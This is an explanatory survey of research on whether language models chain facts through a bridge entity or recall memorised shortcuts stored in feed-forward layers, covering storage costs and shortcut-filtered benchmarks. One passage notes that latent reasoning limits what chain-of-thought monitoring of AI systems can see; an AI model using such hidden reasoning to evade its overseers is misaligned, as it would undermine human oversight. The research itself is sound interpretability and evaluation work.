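# Memorised facts in feed-forward layers as a shortcut around latent multi-step reasoning in language models

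## Answering a composed question with and without its intermediate step

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next word in a text. Given the words "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is", a competent model puts most of that probability on "Paris". A person working the answer out would use two facts: the Eiffel Tower stands in France, and the capital of France is Paris. A model may do something similar internally, without writing "France". But many texts mention the Eiffel Tower and Paris together, so a model may instead have learned to go straight from one name to the other, without using France. The output is the same either way. Much of the research on telling the two apart concerns the model's feed-forward blocks, because they seem to hold much of its factual knowledge and are therefore the most likely place for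 a direct link between the two names to be stored.

### From a text to its next word

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its hidden state. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), this vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3), each consisting of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block.

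Both blocks work by addition. Each reads the hidden state, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Writing $x_i^{l}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, one layer does this:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Attention takes in the hidden states of the current token and all earlier ones, so it can carry information between positions. The feed-forward block (FFN in the formula, MLP in many papers) takes in only the hidden state at a single position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

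A token cannot attend to later tokens. In the Eiffel Tower question above, the words "capital of the country" come before the name, so the model can use them when it processes "Tower". In a sentence such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", the name comes first, so the relation cannot affect what the model retrieves at "Colosseum".

The layers also run in a fixed order, once per token, so only later layers can use what a feed-forward block retrieves in layer 20. A model that needs two facts in sequence within one pass has to retrieve the first early enough to leave layers for retrieving the second.

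### Hops and bridge entities

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, country, France). A composed question chains two or more facts, with the object of one as the subject of the next. Each use of a fact is called a hop. The entity that joins two hops is the bridge entity, which the question describes ("the country where the Eiffel Tower stands") but doesn't name. If $f$ takes a landmark to its country and $g$ takes a country to its capital, the question asks for $g(f(x))$, and the dispute is over whether the model computes $f(x)$ as an intermediate step.

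A model can also write the bridge entity down before it answers. Writing out intermediate steps in this way is called chain of thought, while working through the hops in hidden states alone is called latent reasoning. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang et al., 2026) calls the two explicit and implicit reasoning. Once the model has written "France", the word becomes part of the input, and the second hop can start from the bottom layer. A model that answers at once has to fit both hops into the same pass, and it leaves no written "France" to inspect.

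Two questions, which Yang, Sun and colleagues use as their opening illustration in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs* (2025), show why this is awkward:

| | Machu Picchu | Eiffel Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Main language of the country where it lies | Capital of the country where it stands |
| First hop | (Machu Picchu, country, Peru) | (Eiffel Tower, country, France) |
| Bridge entity | Peru | France |
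| Second hop | (Peru, main language, Spanish) | (France, capital, Paris) |
| Answer | Spanish | Paris |
| Simpler fact with the same answer | None obvious | (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris) |

The two questions have the same structure, but the Eiffel Tower stands in its country's capital, so a model could answer correctly by ignoring most of the question and giving the place most closely associated with the tower. The same approach would give "Peru" or "Cusco" for Machu Picchu, which is wrong. Yang, Sun and colleagues therefore use the Machu Picchu question to illustrate latent reasoning and the Eiffel Tower question to illustrate a shortcut. When they converted the hidden state at the end of each name into words, "Peru" came first in their sample for Machu Picchu, while the sample for the Eiffel Tower contained "tower", "monument" and "Seine" but not "France". This fits their interpretation,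 though the samples show only a couple of dozen of the thousand highest-scoring words.

A model may also be able to answer the Machu Picchu question without identifying the country, because histories of the site mention the Spanish conquest and "Spanish" is a decent guess for any question about a country's language. Reading a question isn't enough to determine its type. Yang, Sun and colleagues sort questions separately for each model by masking parts of the question and checking whether the model still produces the answer.

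A correct "Paris" is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached the answer. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an accuracy score cannot separate memorised knowledge from reasoning. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave Llama 3 3B, a small open model from Meta, a range of two-step tasks, including landmark to country to capital, and looked for the intermediate answer in its hidden states. They could clearly detect the opposite of a word before its Spanish translation when the model was asked for that translation. But they could not detect a film's director when the model was asked for the director's birth year, even on questions it answered correctly. Across tasks, accuracy accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how detectable the intermediate answer was ($r^2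 = 0.22$).

### Four routes to a right answer

When a model chains the hops, an early or middle layer turns "the country where the Eiffel Tower stands" into some representation of France, and a later layer combines that with "capital" to retrieve Paris. The answer depends on the bridge entity, France, so replacing it with Italy partway through should change the answer to Rome. The model needs to store the capital of France only once to answer the same question about any landmark in the country.

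**Recalling a stored link.** The model goes from the first entity to the answer because training left a direct connection between them. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, describe this as treating the whole chain of relations as a single relation, so that the model in effect stores (next Olympic Games, continent of the host country, Asia) as a fact. They attribute this to the first entity and the final answer appearing in the same passage of training text. For a question about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, they counted 35,435 co-occurrences of "Twitter" and "United States of America" in Wikipedia. For a question about where the maker of Fanta has its headquarters, they counted 25,834 co-occurrences of "Fanta" and "Atlanta". A question about the head of state of Jerry Rivers's country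 connects "Jerry Rivers" and "Donald Trump", which never co-occur. More than two thirds of the 3,000 chains they checked had at least some co-occurrence. These counts show where a model had the opportunity to learn a direct link, but they don't establish that it learned one.

A model can answer a composed question by guessing the most common answer of the right type. Using only the phrase "main language of the country", and no information about Machu Picchu, it can answer "Spanish" or "English" and will often be right. Questions with many possible answers, none of them dominant, make such guesses less likely to succeed. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt designed each question template so that always giving the most likely answer would score under 5%.

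**Adding up independent contributions.** In the least obvious route, separate parts of the model each raise the score of the correct answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied how Pythia-2.8b, another small open model, completes sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) read the name and raised the scores of things connected with the Colosseum, including Italy and Rome. Other heads read the relation and raised the scores of countries in general, such as Italy and Spain. These contributions add up, and Italy receives them from both groups, so neither group has to determine the answer alone. The heads were quite indiscriminate. One that extracts a person's sport still raised the score of "basketball" when the sentence was about Michael Jordan's country.

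This mechanism could produce "Paris". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Eiffel Tower" adds 3 points each to Paris, France and iron, while "capital" adds 2 points each to Paris, Rome and Canberra. Paris ends up with 5 points, and nothing else has more than 3. France also receives points, but it isn't used as a step toward the answer. Chughtai and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism only for single facts. It plausibly extends to composed questions, but that still needs evidence.

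In the strict sense, a memorised shortcut is a direct connection from the first entity to the final answer that yields the answer without the bridge entity. Only the stored link fits this definition. Guessing involves no connection to the first entity. Adding up is a borderline case. It uses a stored association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, but that association is ordinary knowledge about which city the tower stands in, and Paris becomes the top answer only with the separate contribution from "capital". Researchers use the term more loosely. Yang, Sun and colleagues, for instance, count an answer that the model can produce from the relation words alone as a factual shortcut, which here would be a guess. Two papers reporting how often models take shortcuts may therefore be counting different things.

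The four routes do not cover every case. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that Llama 3 3B tended to show no intermediate answer on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's representation brings it close to the answer ($r^2 = 0.65$ across tasks). The same vector works for every film in a task, so it is not a memorised link between one film and one year. A missing bridge entity therefore does not establish that the model memorised the answer. The number of hops can also be unclear. Greenblatt gives the example of asking on what day of the month the 17th US president was born. This looks like two hops, but "17th US president" so often introduces Andrew Johnson that a model may treat the phrase as another name for him.

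A model can use several routes at once, because every block adds to the same hidden state. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, expect a prediction to draw on multiple pathways, from shallow matching of words that occur together to genuine chaining. On questions with more than two hops, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, could sometimes read the final answer from the hidden states at an earlier layer than the bridge entity. They propose that early feed-forward blocks recall many related facts and later attention blocks select from them. If that is right, researchers will often have to ask how much each route contributed to an answer rather than which route the model took.

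### Why the route matters, and how to find it

A model that chains hops can answer for any landmark whose country it has learned, while a stored link covers only the pairs supplied in training. A stored link can also leave an answer out of date after someone corrects a fact. In an example from Ju and colleagues, an edit moves the next Olympic Games from Japan to France, but a model with a stored link still answers "Asia" when asked for the continent. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) stresses that people who monitor AI systems by reading their chain of thought need to know how much reasoning a model can do without one. Correct answers that come from memory inflate estimates of this ability. Greenblatt tried to screen out such answers and still measured 60% accuracy on two-hop questions for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model since superseded, but *The Depth Ceiling* (2026)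 presents evidence that models struggle to carry out complex planning entirely in hidden states.

Researchers use several kinds of evidence to judge whether a model answers a composed question through its intermediate step or recalls a memorised answer. Storage arguments concern how feed-forward weights could hold a fact, and how much more capacity a model would need to store composed facts as well as single ones. Question-answering tests use questions whose first entity and answer seldom or never appear in the same passage, which makes co-occurrence a poor explanation for success. Other researchers look for signs of the bridge entity in the hidden states, often with the logit lens, which passes a hidden state from a middle layer through the model's output layer to see which words it makes most likely. In activation patching, researchers replace a hidden state with one from another run or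 layer and observe how the answer changes. Knowledge editing changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer for one chosen fact, and a composed answer that depends on that fact should then change too. Researchers can also delete the feed-forward weights that seem to carry a memorised answer and see which questions the model can still answer. Training a model on invented facts lets them ensure that no passage in its training data links the first entity to the answer. Finally, some researchers change the architecture, for example by building looped transformers, which pass hidden states through the same layers more than once, so the second hop may be able to use facts stored in layers that the computation has already passed through.

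## How feed-forward layers store facts and what a stored composed fact costs

A feed-forward block could hold a direct link from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris" the same way it holds an ordinary fact. Some of its weights detect a pattern in the hidden state, and others add a particular vector when the pattern is present. The link takes up space in the weights, as do the facts a model needs to work out the answer. Comparing the two amounts gives a rough idea of when memorising composed answers would take less space.

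### Keys and values

A feed-forward block consists of two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it like this, leaving out constant terms:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = f(xK^{\top})V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, the key $k_i$ is a row of the first matrix, and the value $v_i$ is a row of the second. The function $f$ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A key and its value make up one neuron. The better the hidden state matches the key, the more of the value the neuron adds to the layer's output.

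For a toy example, take a hidden state with only four entries, standing for Eiffel Tower, Colosseum, Paris and Rome. (The entries of real hidden states rarely have such tidy meanings.) At the token "Tower" the hidden state is $x = (1, 0.2, 0, 0)$, where the 0.2 reflects some resemblance between famous landmarks. One neuron has the key $k = (2, -1, 0, 0)$ and the value $v = (0, 0, 1, 0)$. Then

$$x \cdot k = 2 \times 1 - 1 \times 0.2 = 1.8, \qquad f(1.8)\,v = (0, 0, 1.8, 0)$$

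and the hidden state becomes $(1, 0.2, 1.8, 0)$, which now points towards Paris. At "Colosseum" the hidden state is $(0.2, 1, 0, 0)$, the match is $-0.6$, and ReLU turns this into zero, so the neuron adds nothing.

This neuron doesn't depend on the relation, so it would push towards Paris even if the question were about the tower's height. A link for the composed question needs a key that also responds to "capital of the country". Suppose a fifth entry of the hidden state records that phrase, and the neuron has a key of 1 for the tower, 1 for the phrase and a constant of $-1$. The total is 1 when both are present, so the neuron writes "Paris", and 0 when only one is present. Such a neuron is a memorised shortcut in the strict sense, because France plays no part in it. It has the same form as a neuron for a single fact, so we can't tell the two apart from the structure of the weights.

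Geva, Schuster and colleagues looked for keys and values of this kind in a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per block. They sampled 160 keys, collected the training passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students what the passages had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Some patterns were shallow, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while others were topics, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the next word of its key's strongest passage for up to 3.5% of neurons. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, so the keys and values are related.

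One reason is that real blocks seem to spread facts over many neurons. In the same model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a block. In at least 68% of cases, the block's top word was not the top word of any single neuron. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, therefore treat the second matrix as a linear associative memory, in which a key is a whole pattern of neuron activity. In its simplest form, such a memory adds up one matrix per fact:

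$$W = \sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}, \qquad W k_i = v_i (k_i \cdot k_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j (k_j \cdot k_i)$$

The first term in the second equation is the fact being retrieved, and the rest is interference from other facts with overlapping keys. If the interference is small enough, the right answer still scores highest, and the block can store more facts than it has neurons.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, constructed feed-forward blocks that work in this way and proved that, for evenly spread keys and values, the number of facts they hold grows as $W/\log W$, where $W$ is now the number of parameters. No scheme can exceed this rate, and assigning one neuron to each fact does worse. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) reports nearly the same growth in trained blocks. The toy neuron therefore illustrates the mechanism but is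 a poor guide to where a fact is stored, and a search for individual "knowledge neurons" may find only part of what stores it. Garcia and colleagues also found that storing a fact wasn't enough for a transformer to use it. Attention supplies an imprecise version of the key, so the right answer has to score higher than the others by some margin.

### How a model recalls a single fact

Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls single facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". The researchers added noise to the tokens of the name, which damaged the prediction, and then restored one hidden state at a time to see which restorations brought the answer back. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the model's original answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer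 15 hidden state at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward blocks' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the sentence, in later layers.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out the sequence in more detail in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. First, early feed-forward blocks add related information to the hidden state at the last token of the subject. For "Iron Man", this hidden state gave high scores to words such as "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Cancelling the output of early feed-forward blocks at this position reduced the share of related words among the 50 highest-scoring words by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

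Next, attention carries information about the relation to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to select the right attribute from the enriched subject and writes it at the last token. This selection is nontrivial, since the right answer ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's own hidden state. In 68.2% of the queries to GPT-2, the output of at least one attention block at the last token had the eventual answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward blocks.

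Attention heads can store facts as well as move information between tokens. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that in 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2, and 39.3% in the 28-layer model GPT-J, the weights of an attention head linked the subject to the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early feed-forward blocks are central to recall in GPT-type models, but that models based on Alibaba's Qwen rely more on attention. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) removed the feed-forward blocks and found that, with enough training, the remaining network stored nearly as much per parameter. Feed-forward blocks are a natural first place to look for a memorised shortcut, partly because they contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, but a search limited to them could miss a shortcut stored in attention.

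### A second fact at the wrong depth

Suppose a 30-layer model stores (France, capital, Paris) only in layer 8. If the prompt is "The capital of France is", layer 8 can retrieve the capital because the prompt names France. In the Eiffel Tower question, the model first has to find France. If it does this in layer 12, layer 8 has already run at that token. Later tokens also pass through layer 8, but attention in each layer reads only what earlier tokens held just before that layer, so France is not available to any token until layer 13. To finish the chain, the model needs the capital of France stored in layer 13 or above.

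In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed that one reason models often fail to combine two facts they know is that the second hop happens in layers where the second fact is missing. On questions that Llama 2 13B answered correctly, they could first read the bridge entity at layer 7.7 on average and the final answer at layer 16.9, out of 40 layers. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the term "depth-local storage" for facts that are missing from the layers where a second hop needs them.

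Some evidence suggests that a model can store the same fact at two depths. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, tested GPT-J on questions whose second hop was a fact that they also asked about directly. Suppressing the bridge entity in the feed-forward output at the last token weakened the answer mainly in layers 17 to 21. For direct questions, Meng and colleagues and others had already traced retrieval to shallower layers at the subject's position. The evidence for the shallower location comes largely from this earlier work.

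Training does not create the higher copy automatically. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) describes small models that learned to chain invented facts. Their lower layers stored the single facts, and their upper layers stored another copy of those that had served as second hops in training. Facts that had appeared only on their own were missing from the upper layers, and the models failed when a new question needed them there. A lower-layer copy is enough to predict a plain statement of a fact, so storing the fact again higher up would not improve the model's predictions of such statements.

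Only a fact that must serve as both a first and a second hop clearly needs storing at two depths, so doubling the storage is an upper estimate. The Eiffel Tower is not the kind of thing a first hop returns, so the tower's country is needed only as a first hop and can be stored only in the lower layers. The capital of France could in principle be stored only in the upper layers, because a name in the prompt is still available there.

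Memorising more facts may leave a model fewer layers for a second hop. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, trained small models on invented biographies and measured how readable the facts were at each depth. In ordinary single-pass models, the facts reached half their final readability at 65% of the model's depth when it had memorised 20,000 people, and at 92% when it had memorised 100,000. Training put no pressure on these models to retrieve facts early, so larger models trained on ordinary text may behave differently.

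A chain can also fail for reasons other than a missing copy. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a small model, training on single facts had taught the upper layers only to turn an already retrieved answer into output. Training those layers on the same single facts, presented as hidden states, substantially raised accuracy on the failing questions without any further composed examples. This fits the storage account well, but *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found a different fault in models that had learned a new fact by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of texts). The models could state the new fact 97–100% of the time, and before fine-tuning they had known 86–91% of the second facts, but they combined the two only about 30% of the time. Inserting the original model's representation of the bridge entity at a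 middle layer repaired many of the failures. In those cases the second fact was available at a usable depth, but the bridge entity was in the wrong form to retrieve it.

Current large models also often fail to combine facts they know. *ImplicitHop* (2026) reports that versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with written reasoning switched off answered only 37–64% of two-hop questions from memory, although they knew every fact involved. Partial duplication of facts could explain these results, but so could bridge entities represented in an unusable form.

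### What it costs to memorise the answers

If chaining requires a second copy of the facts, a model might do better to memorise the composed answers. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, give formulas for the comparison. With $N$ entities and $R$ facts about each, where every answer is another entity, one table of single facts takes

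$$N R \log_2 N \text{ bits.}$$

With $N$ entities and $R$ relations, a table of single facts takes $NR \log_2 N$ bits. A model that answers two-hop questions by chaining single facts, with a copy of the table at each of two depths, needs twice that. A model that memorises each two-hop answer separately needs $N R^2 \log_2 N$ bits for those answers, because each of the $NR$ first hops can be followed by $R$ possible second hops.

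A convenient example is the set of invented facts on which Fu and colleagues trained models. It has 500 entities with 10 facts each, which gives 5,000 single facts and 50,000 two-hop chains. Picking one entity out of 500 takes $\log_2 500 \approx 9$ bits. The last column of the table lists the parameters needed to store these bits, based on the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

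| What the model stores | Composed questions covered | Bits | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the single facts | Few or none | 45,000 | 22,000 |
| One copy plus 1,000 composed answers | Those 1,000 | 54,000 | 27,000 |
| Two copies of the single facts | All 50,000 | 90,000 | 45,000 |
| One copy plus every composed answer | All 50,000 | 493,000 | 247,000 |

Memorising everything costs more than five times as much as keeping two copies. But a model rarely needs everything. If its training text ever asks for only $m$ composed answers, memorising them adds about $9m$ bits, while a second copy adds $9 \times 5{,}000$ bits. Memorising is cheaper when $m$ is below 5,000, or a tenth of all the chains. The 9 bits cancel out, so the threshold doesn't depend on how many bits an answer takes. (A model that can run the same layers twice would in principle need only the first row.)

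The threshold falls when many questions share the same second fact. If 1,000 landmarks are spread over 50 countries, memorising the capital for each landmark means storing 1,000 answers, but chaining needs only 50 capitals in the upper layers. If 1,000 films have 1,000 different directors, storing the directors' birth years takes 1,000 entries either way, so chaining saves no storage. On this reasoning, memorised shortcuts should be more common where few first entities lead to each bridge entity.

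The calculation is only an illustration. It leaves out the weights needed to recognise names, to move the bridge entity between tokens and to combine it with the second relation. It assumes that every answer is equally likely and unrelated to the others, which is false of real facts. The Eiffel Tower's answer, for example, needs no extra storage, because the model already stores the tower's city. The calculation also assumes that training always finds the most compact arrangement.

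### Measured capacity, and models that memorise anyway

Allen-Zhu and Li obtained the rate of 2 bits per parameter by training models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Because they had generated the facts at random, they knew how much information the biographies contained and could calculate the minimum number of bits a model needed to predict them as well as it did. Models of many shapes and sizes reached about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter by Morris and colleagues.

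A large model could memorise many two-hop answers without running out of space. At 2 bits each, 7 billion parameters hold 14 billion bits. For a million entities with 10 facts each, at about 20 bits per answer, the single facts would take up 0.2 billion bits and all 100 million two-hop answers another 2 billion. The model could hold both, but not the billion three-hop answers, which would need 20 billion bits. Real data may require more capacity, though. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

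Large models probably lack enough exposure to composed facts. Few texts state the composed answer for an obscure entity even once, let alone 1,000 times, and irrelevant text makes rare facts even harder to retain. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when seven eighths of its training text was junk, even though each useful fact appeared 100 times during training. Limited exposure would favour shortcuts between names that often appear together, as Ju and colleagues propose.

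Johnston and colleagues tested the capacity argument directly. They invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, each with 17 randomly chosen relations to other people, such as "mother" or "boss", and four other properties, such as an employer. They then trained small transformers, with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, on ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question. To estimate how much a model had stored, they subtracted its remaining prediction error from the total information in the data. That total depends on how the model is assumed to answer two-hop questions. It includes each fact once if the model reuses one table of facts, twice if it keeps two tables, and every two-hop answer separately if it memorises the answers.

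Assuming two tables gave the result closest to 2 bits per parameter. When the models wrote out the intermediate person before answering, the results fitted a single table better, as expected. Performance on new questions also supported the two-table assumption. The models could answer unseen two-hop questions if each fact had appeared in the same position in other two-hop questions. They failed when the researchers had kept a fact out of that position, even though every fact also appeared as a separate question.

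Johnston and colleagues don't regard the capacity result as conclusive. On single-fact questions, their models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter, a fifth less than the assumed capacity. That gap is small next to the nearly twofold difference between storing one table and storing two. But the two-hop results also followed curves that a fixed capacity doesn't explain, and the method tests the assumed capacity and the assumed algorithm together.

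In a second experiment, Johnston and colleagues gave each person only four relations. The models now memorised the two-hop answers one by one, hardly learned the single facts and could not answer any of the questions held out of training. This is probably because fewer relations make fewer distinct two-hop questions, so each appears more often. Each two-hop question now had 2.5 times as much influence on the training error as a single-fact question, compared with about 0.6 times with 17 relations. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the models filled their capacity with memorised answers early on. To learn the single facts, the models would have had to give up some of these answers and do worse for a while, so training never moved them to the better solution. They had enough parameters to do substantially better by chaining single facts, so this is the clearest evidence that comparing the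 capacity each route needs doesn't reliably predict which one a model will learn.

Applying the method to an existing large model is harder still. Johnston and colleagues knew exactly what information their training data contained, but nobody can calculate this for a large part of the internet. Even a good estimate would describe the model as a whole. They suspect that their own models combined chaining with some memorised answers, and a total number of bits can't be used to tell which questions were answered which way. Finding the capital of France in the upper layers doesn't help either, because a model can store a fact where chaining would need it and still answer from a direct link. Supervised probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read the intermediate person from hidden states, did about as well on models that memorised as on models that appeared to chain.

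## Question-answering tests that try to rule shortcuts out

Researchers can test whether a model can chain facts by asking composed questions whose answers it is unlikely to have memorised. They first check that the model answers correctly about each single fact. Then they ask the composed question, require an answer with no written steps, and count how often the model is right. If memorised answers and lucky guesses are both implausible, a high score is evidence that the model reached its answers through the bridge entity. The method needs no access to the weights, so researchers can use it on closed commercial models.

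These tests provide evidence of latent multi-step reasoning by ruling out other explanations for correct answers, so the conclusion can be wrong if the questions miss one. Low scores are also hard to interpret. A model may know both facts but fail to combine them because it stores the second only in early layers, and this failure wouldn't show that it relies on memorised answers when it succeeds.

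### How SOCRATES removed shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a dataset called SOCRATES to try to rule out shortcuts. They drew facts from Wikidata and looked for pairs of relations that are each well known but that texts seldom combine, such as a person's birth year and the city that hosted the Winter Olympics in that year. They avoided relations that change over time, such as a company's chief executive. They also avoided questions with only a few possible answers, such as those about blood types.

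Next they removed questions where a simpler fact gives the same answer. Scarlett Johansson was born in the United States in 1984, the year it hosted the Summer Olympics. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in her birth year could answer correctly by giving her country of birth, much as it could answer the Eiffel Tower question with the tower's city.

Some names also make the bridge entity easy to guess. The University of Washington sounds American, so a question about the anthem of its country takes little more than one hop. Yang and colleagues asked two small models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, to guess the country from the name alone, and dropped the question if either succeeded. Neither model guessed that the International Graduate School of English is in South Korea, so it was kept. About 100,000 questions remained.

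Yang and colleagues made their largest cut by searching 4.8 billion documents from public training collections and removing every question whose first entity and answer appeared in the same document, under any name that Wikidata lists for them. They also required the two entities in each single fact to appear together at least once. About 32,000 questions remained, most of them with years as bridge entities. The researchers then reduced the number of these, which left 7,232 questions in total.

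The last filters depend on the model under test. Turid Balke, a Norwegian actress, was born in 1921, the year for which Albert Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics. One model gave Einstein as the winner in her birth year, but it also gave Einstein when the prompt said only "In the year, the Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to". Yang and colleagues discarded such answers as possible guesses. They also discarded answers in which the model listed several candidates or wrote the bridge entity first. They then calculated what they call latent composability:

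$$\text{latent composability} = \frac{\text{composed questions answered correctly}}{\text{composed questions whose single facts the model knows}}$$

Both counts leave out the discarded cases. The guessing filter removes only correct answers, so any mistakes it makes will lower a model's score.

Models scored about three times as high on average on a dataset with nearly the same mix of relations but no protection against shortcuts as they did on the filtered dataset. Yang and colleagues also checked Compositional Celebrities, an earlier dataset by Press and colleagues, against one training collection. The first entity and the answer appeared together in at least one document for 85% of its questions, and for all of those about the capital of a celebrity's country. Success on Compositional Celebrities is therefore much weaker evidence of chaining.

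### Why countries and years gave such different results

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models, all since superseded. These were the results for the two best:

| Bridge entity | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| Country | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Year | 5.7% | 6.7% |

The overall scores are close to the scores for years because about 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge entity. If the filters had left mostly country questions, the same models would have looked like capable latent reasoners. However, the country result is based on only 166 questions in SOCRATES, and 123 of them ask for a national anthem.

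The models were mostly capable of answering the year questions. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it correctly answered 92.8% of the questions whose individual facts it could recall. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step "only internally" didn't help.

Missed co-occurrences probably don't explain the models' success on country questions. Nobody outside the companies could search the training text of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Yang and colleagues searched the 4.8 billion documents instead. They then used Google Search, which covered roughly 400 billion documents, to remove more of the country questions. Scores fell by an average of only 3% of their previous value, though only five models had enough questions left to compare.

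The storage argument doesn't explain the contrast either. Thousands of people share each birth year, so a model could answer for all of them with one upper-layer copy of each year's prizewinner. That is about as efficient as storing one anthem per country. Yang and colleagues suggest that training text may combine facts about countries more often, which could teach models to chain them, but they say this is untested.

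Models may also answer some questions whose bridge entity is a country by adding up separate associations. For example, the Royal University of Law and Economics is in Cambodia, whose anthem is "Nokor Reach". A model might associate the university with Cambodian things in general and "national anthem" with anthems, and "Nokor Reach" fits both. This can work even if the university and the anthem never appear in the same document, because other texts can connect each of them with Cambodia. It's debatable whether a vague cluster of Cambodian associations counts as a bridge entity.

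Years have no comparable cluster. Ryan Cayabyab, a Filipino composer, was born in 1954, when Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and nothing else obvious connects the two men. Correctly naming the chemistry laureate from Cayabyab's birth year is therefore better evidence of chaining than correctly naming an anthem. But rough guesses could account for some of the score of about 6%, since a model that placed Cayabyab's birth around the middle of the century and named a famous chemist would sometimes be right.

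Yang and colleagues avoided the problem of hidden training text for one small model, OLMo 7B, because its developers published all of its training text and the order in which it was used. They found 110 questions for which the model could recall both facts at some stage of training and for which guessing seemed unlikely. The first entity and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence. OLMo answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, and in 12 cases it did so only after learning both single facts. This order is what we would expect if the model chained the facts, although testing 557 checkpoints (saved versions of the model) gave it many chances to be right by accident.

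### Linking facts through numbers

A dataset from January 2026, the source of the 60% score for Gemini 3 Pro mentioned earlier, also makes a memorised link unlikely, by joining facts through numbers. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium is element 37, so the year is 1937 and the winner is Roger Martin du Gard. Writers ordinarily have no reason to connect rubidium with a French novelist, and even a long document that mentioned both would not teach a model that one is the answer to a question about the other.

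The designer could also combine almost any question that has a number as its answer with almost any numbered list. A model would have to memorise each combination separately, and would gain little from doing so because the combinations rarely appear in text. The templates keep the score from guessing under 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions, and 96.8% of the composed ones when it could write out its reasoning, so ignorance of the facts isn't the main obstacle.

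These are the scores without written reasoning:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

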